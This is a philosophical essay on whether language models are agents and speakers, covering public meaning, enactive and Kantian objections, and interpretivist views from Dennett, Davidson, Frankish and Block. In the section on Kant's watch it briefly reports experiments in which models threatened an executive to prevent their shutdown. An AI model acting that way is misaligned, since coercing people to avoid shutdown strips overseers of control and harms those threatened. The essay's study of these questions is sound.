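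The reply has a weak spot in Austin's wording. He defined the phatic act as uttering words belonging to a vocabulary "and *as* belonging to" it, and he denied that a monkey performs one if it happens to make a noise just like "go". Green takes the "as" to require only the right kind of sensitivity. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could take it to require treating the words as language, and they argue that a transformer can't distinguish vectors that encode English sentences from vectors that encode the brain activity of a fish. If they are right, models don't even perform phatic acts. But a stricter reading of Austin wouldn't undermine the broader point about public meaning, which is supported by cases unrelated to models. Leighton mentions a scribbled note reading "It's raining", which somebody wrote absentmindedly and meant nothing by. A passer-by can still read it and go back for an umbrella.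 A two-year-old who points at a cookie and says "want" communicates without intending her father to recognise her intention.

Other philosophers get to public meaning through history. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, whose view Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss at length, argue that a student who has read one false sentence about the mathematician Peano can still refer to him, because she picked up the name from people who used it for him. A model picks up its words from the same people. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that borrowing a name takes an intention to use it as others do, since somebody who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark is no longer talking about the emperor. The aardvark shows that a new intention can *break* the link to earlier use. It doesn't show that keeping the link takes an intention of its own, and a model with no intentions at all would be in no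 position to break it. (A related defence uses names that a model coins itself, and belongs with the view that predictable behaviour is agency enough.)

Nobody at the restaurant wrote the couple's particular confirmation email or thought about them when the system sent it. The email still means that a table for two is waiting at eight, it is false if there isn't one, and the couple can hold the restaurant to it. The commitment belongs to the people who set up the system. If the restaurant replaces the automatic email with a language model, both the meaning and the commitment can stay the same.

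None of this makes the model a speaker, and Green doesn't claim it does. Critics who want to show that fluency falls short of agency should probably welcome his view, because they don't need to claim that model outputs are meaningless. That claim is hard to defend, given how much people learn from those outputs, and it makes the objection depend on disputed theories of reference. If "It's booked" can have its ordinary meaning when nobody means it, then a system can produce a lot of meaningful language without being capable of telling anybody anything.

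## The objection that an agent must have goals of its own

Many philosophers who deny that language models are agents think a bacterium is one, because it can starve. They think this even though a bacterium can't tell anybody anything either and has no theory about what other creatures believe. In their view, agency begins with having something at stake, and promises and conversation come much later. Keshet's argument allowed that models could have simple purposes, like those of a dog that steals a sausage, but these philosophers deny that models have even those.

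Many people who raise this objection take the enactive approach in cognitive science. They think of a mind as something a living body does in coping with its surroundings, so they don't think a program can have a mind just by processing information in the right way.

### A bacterium and some sugar

In 2009 Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde compared definitions of agency from software engineering, robotics, philosophy and psychology. According to Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, what the definitions had in common was "a system doing something by itself according to some goals or norms". The 2009 team turned this into three conditions, each necessary and together sufficient:

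1. Individuality: the system produces itself, or at least keeps itself going, and so marks itself off from its surroundings.
2. Normativity: the need to keep itself going gives the system standards, because some things help it and others harm it.
3. Interactional asymmetry: the system is the source of its dealings with its surroundings, and it adjusts them according to those standards.

A bacterium swimming toward a higher concentration of sugar meets all three conditions. Its metabolism makes the molecules that carry out the metabolism and the membrane that holds them together, so no outside observer has to decide where the bacterium ends. The bacterium falls apart if this process stops, so sugar is good for it and a poison that breaks down the membrane is bad for it, whether or not anyone judges them so.

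It also acts to reach the sugar. A bacterium such as *E. coli* swims in a straight run, tumbles, and sets off again in a random direction. If the sugar gets more concentrated along the way, the bacterium delays its next tumble. Its runs toward the food therefore last longer than its runs away from it, and it gradually gets there. If a current carried it to the sugar instead, it would eat just as well, but it wouldn't have acted. Barandiaran and Almendros compare this to being a patient in hospital, where the nurse does the work that serves the patient's needs.

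Julius Adler showed in 1969 that *E. coli* swims not only toward sugar but also toward some chemicals it can't use as food. Its receptors respond to certain molecules because ancestors with such receptors left more descendants. Evolution therefore explains why the bacterium swims toward sugar, while metabolism explains only why sugar is good for it. So even in the showcase example, the goal originated outside the individual.

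Barandiaran and Almendros think an agent can have goals that don't serve its metabolism. Animals with nervous systems form habits that support one another, and people preserve an identity by acting on it. Someone who thinks of herself as a philosopher will struggle over a paragraph that makes no difference to her survival. A concierge who prides herself on never losing a reservation likewise has a standard of her own, although her survival doesn't depend on meeting it.

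### The same conditions for a language model

Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that a language model lacks individuality and normativity, and partly lacks interactional asymmetry.

A language model most clearly fails the condition of individuality, because it doesn't produce or maintain any of the machinery it runs on. Engineers build the model, and other people keep the servers running. It's also hard to say what the individual would be. The stored parameters do nothing until a computer runs them, and the computer works the same way whatever program it is running. The same parameters may be handling ten thousand conversations at once, and it is unclear whether that makes one individual or ten thousand.

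Dependence on others can't by itself rule out agency. A patient on a ventilator needs machines and nurses for every breath, and she can still write a note asking them to stop. But her body keeps making its own cells, and the model does nothing comparable. Barandiaran and Almendros seem right that models fail this condition. They don't settle whether only things that make themselves can act, or whether self-making is just how the agents we know happened to come about.

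Barandiaran and Almendros argue that models fail on normativity because the standard for a model's output comes from outside it. In pretraining, developers chose that standard, which is accuracy in predicting text. The model is also in no danger of breaking down if it does badly. As evidence that models have no standards of their own, they observe that models can often find errors in their earlier output if someone asks, but never notice them unprompted.

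That description fit the chatbots of 2023, but it doesn't fit newer systems. Reasoning models often abandon a mistaken step halfway through an answer without anyone pointing it out, and a model with a booking tool can request a table at 8:30 when the restaurant turns down 8:00. Both change what they are doing because something went wrong. The point about danger still holds, though, because the model is unaffected if it stops after one try and the couple go without dinner.

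Barandiaran and Almendros have a useful term, "purpose-structured", for what models do instead of acting with a purpose. The training text comes from people who had purposes, and the output follows the same patterns. For example, a model puts the steps of a recipe in the right order because it learned from recipes by cooks who wanted to eat the results.

Barandiaran and Almendros are more generous about interactional asymmetry. A bare model does nothing until it receives a prompt, and it keeps no trace of the exchange. They compare it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and has to leave himself notes and photographs. But each token the model produces becomes part of its next input, so it partly sets the conditions for what it does next. Software that adds memory, planning and tools increases this influence, and they accept that such a system can partly overcome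 its reactive nature.

Needing a prompt is a weak reason to deny that a model has agency, because the concierge also sat at her desk until the couple asked for a table. She would have got up for lunch without being asked, however, and the model has nothing corresponding to hunger that would make it act without a prompt.

Barandiaran and Almendros call a chatbot an "interlocutor automaton" and a "library-that-talks", but they still argue that such systems can deeply change what people are able to do. They also admit that whether models are agents depends on what one thinks a mind is. If having a mind means drawing the right inferences from representations of the world, it is difficult to deny that models are agents. *Going Whole Hog* (Cappelen and Dever, 2025) defends the view that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent.

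### Kant's watch

A much older version of the objection doesn't need the three conditions. Immanuel Kant, in the *Critique of Judgment* (1790), contrasted a watch with a living thing. In a watch, one wheel moves another because a watchmaker arranged them that way. An organism organises the matter it consists of. It grows, repairs itself and reproduces, and Kant called it a "natural purpose" because its parts serve an end that no craftsman gave it. Someone who accepts this distinction can argue as follows:

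1. Behaviour is an action only if it aims at a goal that belongs to the one behaving.
2. An artifact has no goals except those that people give it from outside.
3. Language models are artifacts.
4. So language models don't act, and since speaking is a kind of acting, they don't speak.

The Kantian can support this by testing whether a false output could be a lie. Suppose the concierge writes "It's booked" without having called anyone. She may have mixed up two reservations by mistake, or she may have deceived the couple deliberately because she dislikes them and wants to ruin their evening. A watch that shows the wrong time can only have malfunctioned, because a watch can't lie. According to the Kantian, the same is true of a model that outputs "It's booked" when there is no table.

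This is a good test, but it no longer clearly favours the Kantian. In Anthropic's experiments, models threatened an executive to prevent a shutdown, and their messages suited that end too well for "malfunction" to explain much. The Kantian can reply that any goal behind the threat came from the training or the prompt, so it wasn't the model's own. But that reply makes the test irrelevant, because the argument then depends entirely on where the goal came from.

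Language models are also hard to classify as either watches or organisms. A watchmaker knows what each wheel is for, but nobody decided what most of a model's parameters would do, so researchers have to investigate a finished network to find, for example, the parts that help work out which noun a pronoun refers to. A Kantian can describe this by separating material autonomy (keeping oneself in existence), cognitive autonomy (finding one's own means to an end), and moral autonomy (judging whether the end is worth pursuing). Models seem to have some cognitive autonomy but no material autonomy. Kant thought that only organisms could be rational, so if cognitive autonomy can exist without material autonomy, he needs a new reason to think that moral autonomy still requires a living body.

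The word "artifact" causes more trouble because it can mean either that a thing has a maker or that it doesn't maintain itself. Suppose a laboratory assembled an exact copy of a natural bacterium, molecule by molecule. The copy would have a maker, but it would swim toward sugar for the same reasons as the original, so if the original acts, the copy does too. The Kantian could reasonably reply that the copy is an organism and therefore not really an artifact, but then having a maker isn't what prevents watches from acting.

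### Talk with something at stake

Birhane and McGann (2024), in *Large Models of What?*, apply the enactive view to language. In their view, language is something people do together, and it depends on embodiment, participation and precariousness. They reject the idea that a language is a finished thing that a big enough dataset could capture.

Embodiment matters because bodies give people reasons to talk. The couple approach the concierge because they will be hungry by eight. Bodies also let people point at what they mean when they can't find the words. Participation matters because what anyone says is incomplete by itself. People respond to what others have said, anticipate a reply, and adjust to each other as they go.

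A living network is precarious, in the technical sense, because its component processes tend to make it fall apart while the organisation of the whole tends to hold it together. Birhane and McGann extend this idea to skills and relationships, which also need upkeep. On their account, a linguistic act eases a tension in some shared activity and usually creates another. For example, "It's booked" ends a couple's worry about dinner, but they then have to find a taxi.

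People who raise this objection compare using a language model to playing a video game whose procedures generate new landscape wherever the player walks. If the player goes right up to a tree, the bark blurs. A model's text can become vague in the same way when someone presses the model for details. The objectors also say the model is no more a collaborator than clay is when a sculptor finds out which shapes will hold.

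Some of this is out of date. Their example of a model losing track comes from a ChatGPT session in April 2023, when it handled each prompt almost separately. They also argue that a text generator can't have or form a reliable relationship to the real world. That claim is too strong for a system that can query the restaurant.

Birhane and McGann's point about participation doesn't depend on such failures. Two people who chat in a lift are keeping up a small relationship, and either of them can be bored or snubbed. A model could say all the right things without risking anything. They think the simplest real case of linguistic interaction is more like playing with a baby who can't talk yet than like producing grammatical sentences. If they are right, fluent text is a strange place to start building a speaker, because babies acquire it last.

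Still, they conclude only that present models can't be linguistic agents "the way humans are". Someone who thinks models have a lower or different grade of agency could agree with that.

### Four ways to own a goal

The most sweeping version of the claim comes from a philosopher's essay in The Conversation, republished in Information Age. The philosopher starts from Franz Brentano's view that mental states are always about something. On this account, picking something out, in perception or thought, is a task performed for a goal. So whether AI agents have mental states depends on whether they have goals of their own, and the philosopher argues that only living beings do. The philosopher traces minds to the processes by which bodies keep themselves alive, starting with simple signals about food and warmth. AI agents have no such processes, so the philosopher concludes that they have no mental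 states and can't be conscious, though this could change if someone created an artificial form of life.

The inference from aboutness to goals is weak. The author says that even seeing becomes a task once we use what reaches our eyes to find our way around. That may be true of using what we see. But a person with a song stuck in her head has the song in mind without using it to do anything, and she may even be trying to get rid of it.

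The essay also addresses the plans that AI agents come up with on their own. The author replies that such sub-goals are meaningless outside the aims that people set, just as running past a defender means nothing unless one is playing football. This is an odd example, since almost all footballers adopt the aim of the game from other people, and some play mainly because a club pays them. The author would presumably say that they care about winning, or at least about the money. But then what matters is caring about the goal, regardless of who set it.

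Not everyone who says that machines lack goals of their own believes that only living things can have them. According to Science and Culture Today's *Is Anyone Home in the Machine?* (2026), Gaurav Suri and Jay McClelland write in *The Emergent Mind* that today's AI systems "generally lack goal systems of their own", because designers choose the training data and the rewards. But Suri thinks engineers could someday build such goal systems into AI.

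At least four meanings are in play, and they give different results for the examples so far.

| A goal is a system's own if... | Bacterium seeking sugar | Concierge booking the table | Model with a booking tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| no designer set it | Yes | Yes | No, if training made it pursue what users ask for |
| no user set it | Yes | No, the couple asked her | No for the table, but yes for trying half past eight |
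| it serves the system's survival | Yes | Only through her wages | No |
| the system endorses it | No, it can't reflect | Usually | In dispute |

Humans pass the test about designers, but mainly because evolution, which shaped what people want, had no aims of its own and so doesn't count as a designer. Parents do have aims. A father may drill his daughter on the violin from the age of three because he wants her to be a violinist. If she still plays at thirty and loves it, the ambition is hers, regardless of where it came from. And if people discovered tomorrow that somebody had designed the human species, they would still believe that humans do things on purpose.

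People regularly fail the test about users, because most work consists of pursuing goals set by somebody else. The concierge wants a table for eight o'clock because the couple do. A soldier under orders may deserve less blame than the officer who gave them, but he still acts.

Survival explains a bacterium's goals better than a person's, since people smoke, go on hunger strike and run into traffic after other people's children. Barandiaran and Almendros could say that a hunger striker is preserving her identity at her body's expense. That is plausible, but "survival" then means keeping up a pattern of habits rather than keeping cells alive, and it is no longer obvious that the pattern has to be in a living body. Their best answer is that a person's habits change as she acts on them, whereas using a model doesn't change its parameters. But the parameters stay fixed because of how companies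 currently run these products. Patrick Butlin argues that systems that learn by reinforcement meet plausible conditions for minimal agency.

Endorsement means being able to consider a goal and stand by it. Harry Frankfurt's example is an addict who wants a drug and wishes he didn't. The craving is his in one sense, but he doesn't identify with it. Endorsement is closely tied to being answerable for what one does, and Dung and Keshet both require something like it for the higher grades of agency. But it can't be a requirement for all agency, because bacteria and babies don't meet it. As with Anscombe's question, asking a model whether it endorses a goal would test only its fluency, so we would need evidence that its reflections change what it does.

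Only the test about designers counts the bacterium and the concierge, but not the model, as having their own goals. It also has the least to do with acting, as the violinist and the copied bacterium show.

### Nothing to lose

This suggests that where a goal came from doesn't settle whose goal it is now. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2024) proposes that to find out whether an AI system has free will, we should ask whether there are good explanatory reasons to view it as an intentional agent that can choose between alternatives. This test doesn't mention origins, and we can ask something similar about goals. Suppose a system tries half past eight, then nine, then another restaurant. If the only good explanation is that it is trying to get a table for two, then getting that table is its goal, even though the couple supplied it.

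A defender of the enactive view can concede the point about origins and still object that the model loses nothing when it fails to reach its goal. A bacterium that can't find sugar dies. If the concierge fails, she may lose a tip, her reputation or at least her good mood. If the model fails, the couple go hungry, but the model is unaffected. The philosopher Keith Frankish similarly remarks that models have no needs.

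A low reward in outcome training doesn't show that the model has lost anything. A failed booking changes the model's parameters, but so does a successful one, and a change is a loss only if it makes things worse *for the model*. Giving the system something to maintain isn't obviously enough either. A robot vacuum returns to its dock when its battery is low. If it didn't, it would stop in the middle of the floor, but it would still work once someone recharged it, unlike a starved bacterium, which breaks down and can't be revived.

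So models do lack something that every living thing has, but it doesn't follow that they need it in order to act. A dying woman might sign a will because she wants her niece to have the house. If a court later throws out the will, she won't be there to lose anything, but she still signed it deliberately. It would be strange if whether her signing counted as an action depended on whether the dead can suffer losses.

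The defender can say that she was still the kind of being to whom things matter, even if this particular failure couldn't hurt her. That is true, but it changes the requirement to having something at stake in general, and this new requirement needs a justification. The best one available appeals to normativity. According to this argument, if the model has nothing at stake, a failed booking disappoints the couple but is not a failure by the model's own standard.

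But intentions seem to set standards too. Anscombe's shopper makes a mistake if he forgets the butter, even if he hates butter and is shopping for a neighbour, because he was using the list to guide what he bought. A system with the target "table for two at eight" uses it in much the same way if it compares the restaurant's answers with the target and changes course when they don't match. The defender can insist that the list guides the man only because he is alive and cares about something, perhaps his neighbour. That may be true, but the argument was supposed to prove it.

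Stakes seem to matter more for accountability than for action. When the concierge apologises, part of what the couple want is for her to feel bad about their dinner. If she doesn't, they can complain to the hotel, which would give her a reason to care. The model can produce a better apology than hers, but it has nothing at stake. This doesn't quite show that only living things can be accountable, since corporations can be too. But a corporation is made up of people who will feel the consequences, and if the couple want someone to feel bad, they will have to complain to the people who put the model on the desk.

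## The view that predictable, reason-like behaviour is agency enough

Some philosophers, called interpretivists, hold that a system has beliefs and desires if ascribing them explains and predicts its behaviour well. On this view, if the best explanation of what a system does is that it is trying to get the couple a table, then it wants to get them one. It doesn't matter whether the system is alive or who gave it its goals. If interpretivists are right, a language model could have beliefs and desires without meeting the conditions that other philosophers set, and the question is which beliefs and desires its behaviour gives us reason to ascribe.

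### The intentional stance

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Daniel Dennett described three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics to its parts. From the design stance, we assume it works as its makers intended, so anyone who sets an alarm clock for seven can predict, without opening it up, that it will ring at seven. From the intentional stance, we treat it as rational. We work out what it ought to believe, given what it can perceive, and what it ought to want, given its needs. Then we predict that it will do what makes sense given both. A thirsty animal that can see a pond will probably walk to it, unless it also believes there is a lion there.

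Dennett wrote that any system whose behaviour we can reliably predict this way, across many situations, is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". This is a stronger claim than the one in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, which describes the stance as a practical strategy that implies nothing about what a system is really like. Frankish (2024) writes in *What are large language models doing?* that Dennett called his view "mild realism" because an interpreter may be detecting a real pattern.

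He also said that we should use the intentional stance only when it predicts things we couldn't feasibly predict otherwise, and that we shouldn't ascribe more detailed beliefs than the predictions require. A thermostat can't tell a room from anything else it might be attached to, so at most it believes that something is too something, rather than that the room is too cold. A chess program is a better candidate for the intentional stance, because hardly anyone could predict its next move from its circuits, but a decent player can often do so by asking which piece the program wants to protect.

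In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald give three criteria for a good explanation of behaviour: its predictions should be accurate, cover a wide range of circumstances, and be easy to work out. "The apple fell because it wanted to" is easy to apply but predicts nothing, because the only way to tell when an apple wants to fall is to watch it fall. "She bought a coffee because she wanted one" predicts that she won't want another after drinking three, and that she may well come back tomorrow.

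None of these criteria mentions a mechanism. Interpretivists point out that ancient people were often right about what their neighbours believed, despite badly mistaken ideas about the brain. To them, having a belief is like being conscientious. Something in a conscientious person's brain must explain why she pays her bills and turns up on time, but we can call her conscientious without knowing what it is.

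Donald Davidson reached a similar view by thinking about translation. He imagined an interpreter who meets a speaker of an unknown language. She can't work out what his words mean without knowing what he believes, and vice versa. Davidson proposed that she assume the speaker is mostly consistent and mostly right about his surroundings, and look for the beliefs and meanings that fit best. He thought that what a fully informed interpreter could learn this way is all there is to know about what the speaker means and believes. He saw no conflict between this view and his claim that a reason must cause the action it explains, because a mental event can be a physical event with physical effects even if no strict law connects beliefs with kinds of brain activity.

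Davidson was stricter than Dennett about what can have beliefs. He thought only creatures with language could, which rules out dogs as well as thermostats. In a 1990 essay on Turing's test, he objected that a judge who sees only typed text can't tell how the machine's words connect to the world. A follower of Davidson would therefore have little basis for interpreting the model without tools. The model with the booking service gives an interpreter more evidence, because she can see its replies change with what the restaurant sends back.

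### A name nobody had used before

People who doubt that language models have beliefs need another explanation of the models' fluency. The psychologist Alison Gopnik suggests that a language model is a cultural technology, like a library or a printing press, which passes on what people have said without believing any of it. Lederman and Mahowald defend this idea, but also describe something that is hard to explain with it.

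The argument starts with copies of a text. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the name refers to the poet because she uses it to refer to him. The name also refers to him in the 423rd copy of the book, and in a copy made by accident when a page blows into a broken photocopier. Copies can refer without having intentions because of how they are causally connected to words that somebody meant.

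But language models also produce sentences that nobody has written before. To explain these, Lederman and Mahowald consider two simpler programs. One picks words at random, choosing common words more often. If it prints "Shakespeare was born in 1564", each word is a copy, but they think the sentence as a whole means nothing, because the word order is an accident. The other program takes real sentences and swaps the names. It might print "Plato was born in 1564", which is false and therefore meaningful. Its sentences have meaning because it preserves the structure of the sentences it works from.

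A language model preserves something broader, which they call intelligibility. A sentence is intelligible if somebody could understand it by the conventions of the language. Models that learn from intelligible text mostly produce intelligible text, and one that learned from gibberish would produce gibberish. Intelligibility requires more than Green's sensitivity to grammar, since a sentence can be grammatical and still be nonsense, but it also lets a model's "It's booked" keep its ordinary meaning.

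New names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, make up an unrelated name for that person, and state true facts using the new name. It produced facts about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and died by execution during the Thermidorian Reaction. This sounds like Robespierre. They also describe a task in which a model draws a picture out of keyboard characters, names its parts, and describes it using the names. In that case the things named didn't exist until the model drew them. Their argument goes roughly like this:

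1. "Marion Starlight", in GPT-4's output, refers to Robespierre.
2. Nobody had used the name for him in the training text, so it didn't inherit its reference from there.
3. No other human intentions explain the reference well.
4. On the standard theory, introducing a name takes an intention to use it for something.
5. So the case is some evidence that the model has intentions.

To support the claim about other human intentions, Lederman and Mahowald consider the people who might supply them. Human raters can't be the source, because a model that never had raters would probably do the task well enough too. The developers' intentions don't seem to be the source either. The maker of a thermometer can give meaning to a reading that nobody has ever thought about, but two teams could build the same model, one as a chatbot and one to measure how probable sentences are, and it would be odd if only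 the chatbot's names referred to anything. The user's intentions don't seem necessary, since a random process might happen to produce the same prompt. Lederman and Mahowald find the reader the most promising alternative, but they think it makes meaning too easy to come by. If a species of frog evolved to make a sound like "rain" only on nights before rain, a listener could learn about the weather from the frog, but the frog wouldn't be using an English word.

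Hattiangadi and Schoubye would reject the first step because they deny that any model output has a literal meaning. Lederman and Mahowald are somewhat sympathetic to a milder view, that most model text is meaningful but newly coined names are not.

The names could also be meaningful without the model having intentions. When the couple books a table, the restaurant's software produces a code such as QX7T. No one has used that code before, and the software doesn't intend anything, but the code refers to their reservation because it was produced under a scheme for labelling reservations. English has a looser scheme for introducing names, and the training text is full of people using it. If a model can inherit the structure of a sentence from its training text, it could perhaps inherit this practice too. Lederman and Mahowald could reply that people set up the restaurant's scheme deliberately,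 whereas nobody set up the model to name Robespierre. But nobody set it up to write new sentences about Plato either, and they think it can do that without intentions.

Novel names are fairly weak evidence of intentions, but interpretivists can argue more simply that ascribing beliefs to models helps us predict what they will output. If a user tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history and asks what else is likely to be true of Lu, the model may output that Lu teaches students and reads French. Anybody can predict this by supposing that the model believes what it was told, though nobody can practically predict it from the model's parameters. The method can even work when the model makes things up. If it outputs that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can expect it to put Lu's office in Cambridge. Lederman and Mahowald accept that if a model contradicted itself about everything, an interpretivist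 would have to say that it believed nothing.

### Representations and dispositions to act

The example of Lu is about belief, but an agent also has to want something. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether models have internal states that represent the world, and whether models are disposed to act in ways that beliefs and desires would explain.

For representation, they collect five conditions from rival theories:

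1. The internal state carries information about the world.
2. It affects what the system does.
3. The system reasons with it in ways that make sense.
4. Its structure mirrors the structure of what it represents.
5. A selective process, such as evolution, produced it.

Their main example is a model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or telling it there was a board. They then trained a second program, called a probe, to guess the contents of each of the 64 squares from the model's internal activity. The probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time. Changing the part of the activity that represented the board changed the model's behaviour. In another test, they left every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves out of the training data, and the model did just as well on those games as on the others.

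This matters for the argument about meaningless outputs, which depended on whether models have internal states that correspond to things and help produce sentences about them. The Othello model shows that learning to predict can create states like these, at least for a board. But Goldstein and Levinstein also report that some researchers think the model chooses its moves with thousands of narrow rules rather than a few general ones, which looks less like reasoning.

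A system can represent something accurately without believing it. Goldstein and Levinstein quote the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who defines belief and desire in terms of each other. To want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that belief were true. On these definitions, a system that never pursues anything has no beliefs, however accurately it represents the board.

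Goldstein and Levinstein don't think a model fails this test just because it only produces text. A person who could only type could still want things. They cite experiments in which Mei and colleagues had models play the Ultimatum Game, where one player proposes how to split some money and both get nothing if the other refuses. GPT-4 tended to ask for a smaller share as the responder if it had previously been the proposer. It may have learned something about the proposer's position, or the earlier round may only have changed the text it was continuing.

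Coding agents are stronger evidence. They break a task into parts, write and test code, and revise their plans when something fails. A natural explanation is that the agent wants to meet the user's specification and has beliefs about the current state of the code. But Goldstein and Levinstein have reservations, because the goals come from users and many agents start each session with no memory of the last one. They also cite the philosopher Raphaël Millière, who argues that current training methods produce shallow, prompt-sensitive tendencies. An agent's apparent goals may be a mix of influences from its training, its instructions and the user's requests.

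The origin of the goals isn't much of a problem, since the concierge also got hers from the couple. The patchwork is a more serious problem, because interpretation requires a stable pattern. If a small change in wording makes a system pursue something else, saying that it had a goal doesn't help predict what it will do. Goldstein and Levinstein think this instability is potentially the most serious threat to the case for beliefs and desires.

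They suggest two replies. Perhaps each session produces a separate agent, so one wants to write poetry and another wants to win at chess. Or perhaps a model has one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and its contradictory statements are lies that serve this goal. The second reply needs independent evidence that the model is lying. If we can call any contradiction a lie, no output could count against the claim that the model has stable beliefs, and the claim would be as empty as saying that an apple wants to fall.

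Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that models have robust representations, but leave open whether they have beliefs, desires and intentions. They recommend testing whether a model keeps its strategy in a game when the prompt changes. They also think the question may be easier for philosophers who define beliefs by their internal role, because researchers can inspect everything inside a network.

### The chat game

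Frankish thinks we can already say what models want. He adopts an interpretivist theory because it is generous to them. Even on this theory, he argues, they have a great many beliefs but only one basic desire.

Frankish tested ChatGPT 3.5 with questions about the novelist Honoré de Balzac. It answered that Balzac married in Berdychiv, Ukraine, that he was not in Rome on his wedding day, that his bride was in Berdychiv too, and that a fan called Sally should go there if she wants to visit the town where he married. Frankish argues that one could predict the gist of these answers only by supposing that the model believed Balzac married in Berdychiv. From the design stance, we could predict that the model would give suitable answers, but not which ones, just as we could with a chatbot whose language we couldn't read. In another trial ChatGPT put the wedding in Paris, but Frankish still thinks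 the same method would reveal millions of other beliefs.

Desires are harder to ascribe. A person who says something usually wants to inform, warn or persuade somebody. Under the intentional stance, we ascribe the desires a system ought to have given its needs, and Frankish can't see what need a model would satisfy by informing anyone. But it is strange to say that something speaks with no aim. He resolves this by comparing the model to a chess computer, which also has no needs. It doesn't play for fun or to pass the time, but we can predict its moves by supposing that it wants to play chess.

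Frankish suggests that language models play the *chat game*. The game's one player receives text from an unknown source and must give replies that are cooperative by the standards of human conversation. He takes these standards from Grice, who held that replies should be informative enough, truthful or well supported, relevant, and clear. Instructions can change the rules for a session, such as by asking for fiction or verse. A model learned the game by imitating records of human conversation, so it sometimes breaks the rules, much as a network trained on chess transcripts would sometimes make illegal moves.

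According to Frankish, ChatGPT said that Balzac married in Berdychiv because it wanted to play the chat game and believed that this was a good move. It thought the move was good because it believed that Balzac married there and that the information was relevant. It had no desire for the user to know where Balzac married. On this view, models perform only one speech act, making a move in the game, and don't assert, advise, warn, apologise or ask questions. When the model without tools outputs "It's booked", it makes a bad move, since nothing supports the claim, but it doesn't lie to the couple or break a promise to them.

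Frankish considers whether the model might instead want to predict the next word. To predict its behaviour from that desire, we would have to ascribe extremely detailed beliefs about sequences of words, so it wouldn't help us much. He also considers whether the model's belief is about the sentence "Balzac was married in Berdychiv" rather than about Balzac. He suspects that both descriptions pick out the same pattern in the model's behaviour, and if so, an interpretivist has no reason to choose between them.

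Frankish admits that if all we knew about people was what they said, the simplest explanation might be that they are just playing the chat game too. But we also see what they do. The concierge calls restaurants, checks the reservations book and runs after guests who have left their umbrellas. To make sense of all that, we have to attribute many desires to her, and some of them also explain what she says.

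People also use language to guide the rest of their behaviour. Someone who accepts that she should avoid monosodium glutamate, and that a certain brand of crackers contains it, won't eat the crackers. Frankish calls this kind of explicit reasoning a "supermind" and compares it to a penthouse that rests on floors of simpler abilities, many of which we share with other animals. He thinks language models have the penthouse without the lower floors. He would build a general intelligence by starting with social robots that have needs of their own and adding language later.

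This argument concerns systems that only produce text. A desire to play the chat game predicts everything that a chatbot does, so there is no reason to ascribe anything more. Frankish's remark about needs can't explain the limit to one desire, because he credits the chess computer with a desire even though it has no needs either.

That reason no longer applies once a model acts. If we suppose a model with a booking tool wants a table for two at about eight, we can predict that it will request half past eight when eight is full, and that it will stop sending requests once it has a confirmation code. We can't predict either from the chat game. Frankish could say that the model only wants to play a larger game that includes making reservations. But he already allows for desires that serve the desire to play, and playing this game well requires getting the table. The model would then want the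 table for the sake of the game, much as the concierge might want it for her wages. So by his own standard, a model that reliably behaves this way has at least one desire about something outside the conversation.

It doesn't follow that the model tells the couple anything. The rules of the chat game already predict that it will report the reservation truthfully, so "It's booked" is no evidence that it wants them to know. Behaviour aimed at what the couple know would be better evidence. Suppose the restaurant cancels at six o'clock, and the system emails the couple, calls them when they don't answer, and stops once it is clear that they have understood. A desire that the couple know about the cancellation predicts this behaviour, but a desire to give good replies doesn't, because nobody has said anything to reply to. If a system did this reliably, an interpretivist would have good reason to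 say that it was informing them.

### A machine that looks everything up

The best-known objection to interpretivism comes from Ned Block's 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. Block imagines programmers who write down every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour. When a judge types a sentence, their machine finds a conversation that starts with that sentence and prints the next line. When the judge replies, it finds one that starts with all three lines, and so on. The machine would do as well as a person for the whole hour. But Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster, because it only looks things up. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how a system produces it.

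Lederman and Mahowald say that if the chatbot ELIZA fooled somebody for an hour, that person would be wrong to credit it with beliefs, because treating it as a lookup table gives more accurate predictions, including of its mistakes. But this doesn't answer Block, whose machine makes no mistakes during the hour. Thinking about the machine's table wouldn't make its replies easier to predict either, because that would mean searching through the table. By Lederman and Mahowald's three criteria, crediting the machine with the belief that it is talking about Balzac explains its replies very well.

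An interpretivist might object that the machine is impossible. If the judge could type any of 1,000 sensible things at each turn, a 30-turn conversation would need 1,000³⁰, or 10⁹⁰, entries, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. So in practice, anything that converses this well must do something cleverer than look up its replies. That may be why we can safely infer intelligence from conversation, but Block's argument is about what intelligence is, so the machine only needs to be conceivable.

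Another answer is that the intelligence in the replies belongs to the programmers, who had to think of every one of them. This seems right, and Block agrees. But an interpretivist who gives this answer admits that more than behaviour matters, since two systems that behave identically could differ in intelligence because of how their replies came about. The remaining option is to insist that the machine does have beliefs, which is consistent but hard to accept.

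The same problem arises when the machine acts. The table could include an entry for every message a restaurant might send, so the machine would try half past eight whenever eight was full. If Block is right, even behaviour that looks thoroughly purposeful isn't enough for agency on its own.

Still, the objection counts more against interpretivism than against language models. A network with billions of parameters can't store anything like 10⁹⁰ replies, and the Othello model did well on games whose openings it had never seen. Block holds that it matters how a system produces its replies, but this leaves open whether a network's way is good enough. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) trace disputes over what models can do to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition, and this dispute seems to be an example. A reasonable compromise would be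 to require, for agency, both a predictable pattern of behaviour and internal states that help explain it.

### Which thing has the beliefs?

An interpreter also has to decide what she is interpreting. When the reply is "It's booked", the belief that a table is reserved might belong to the network, to the helpful assistant the network seems to be, or to the whole system of network, software and memory.

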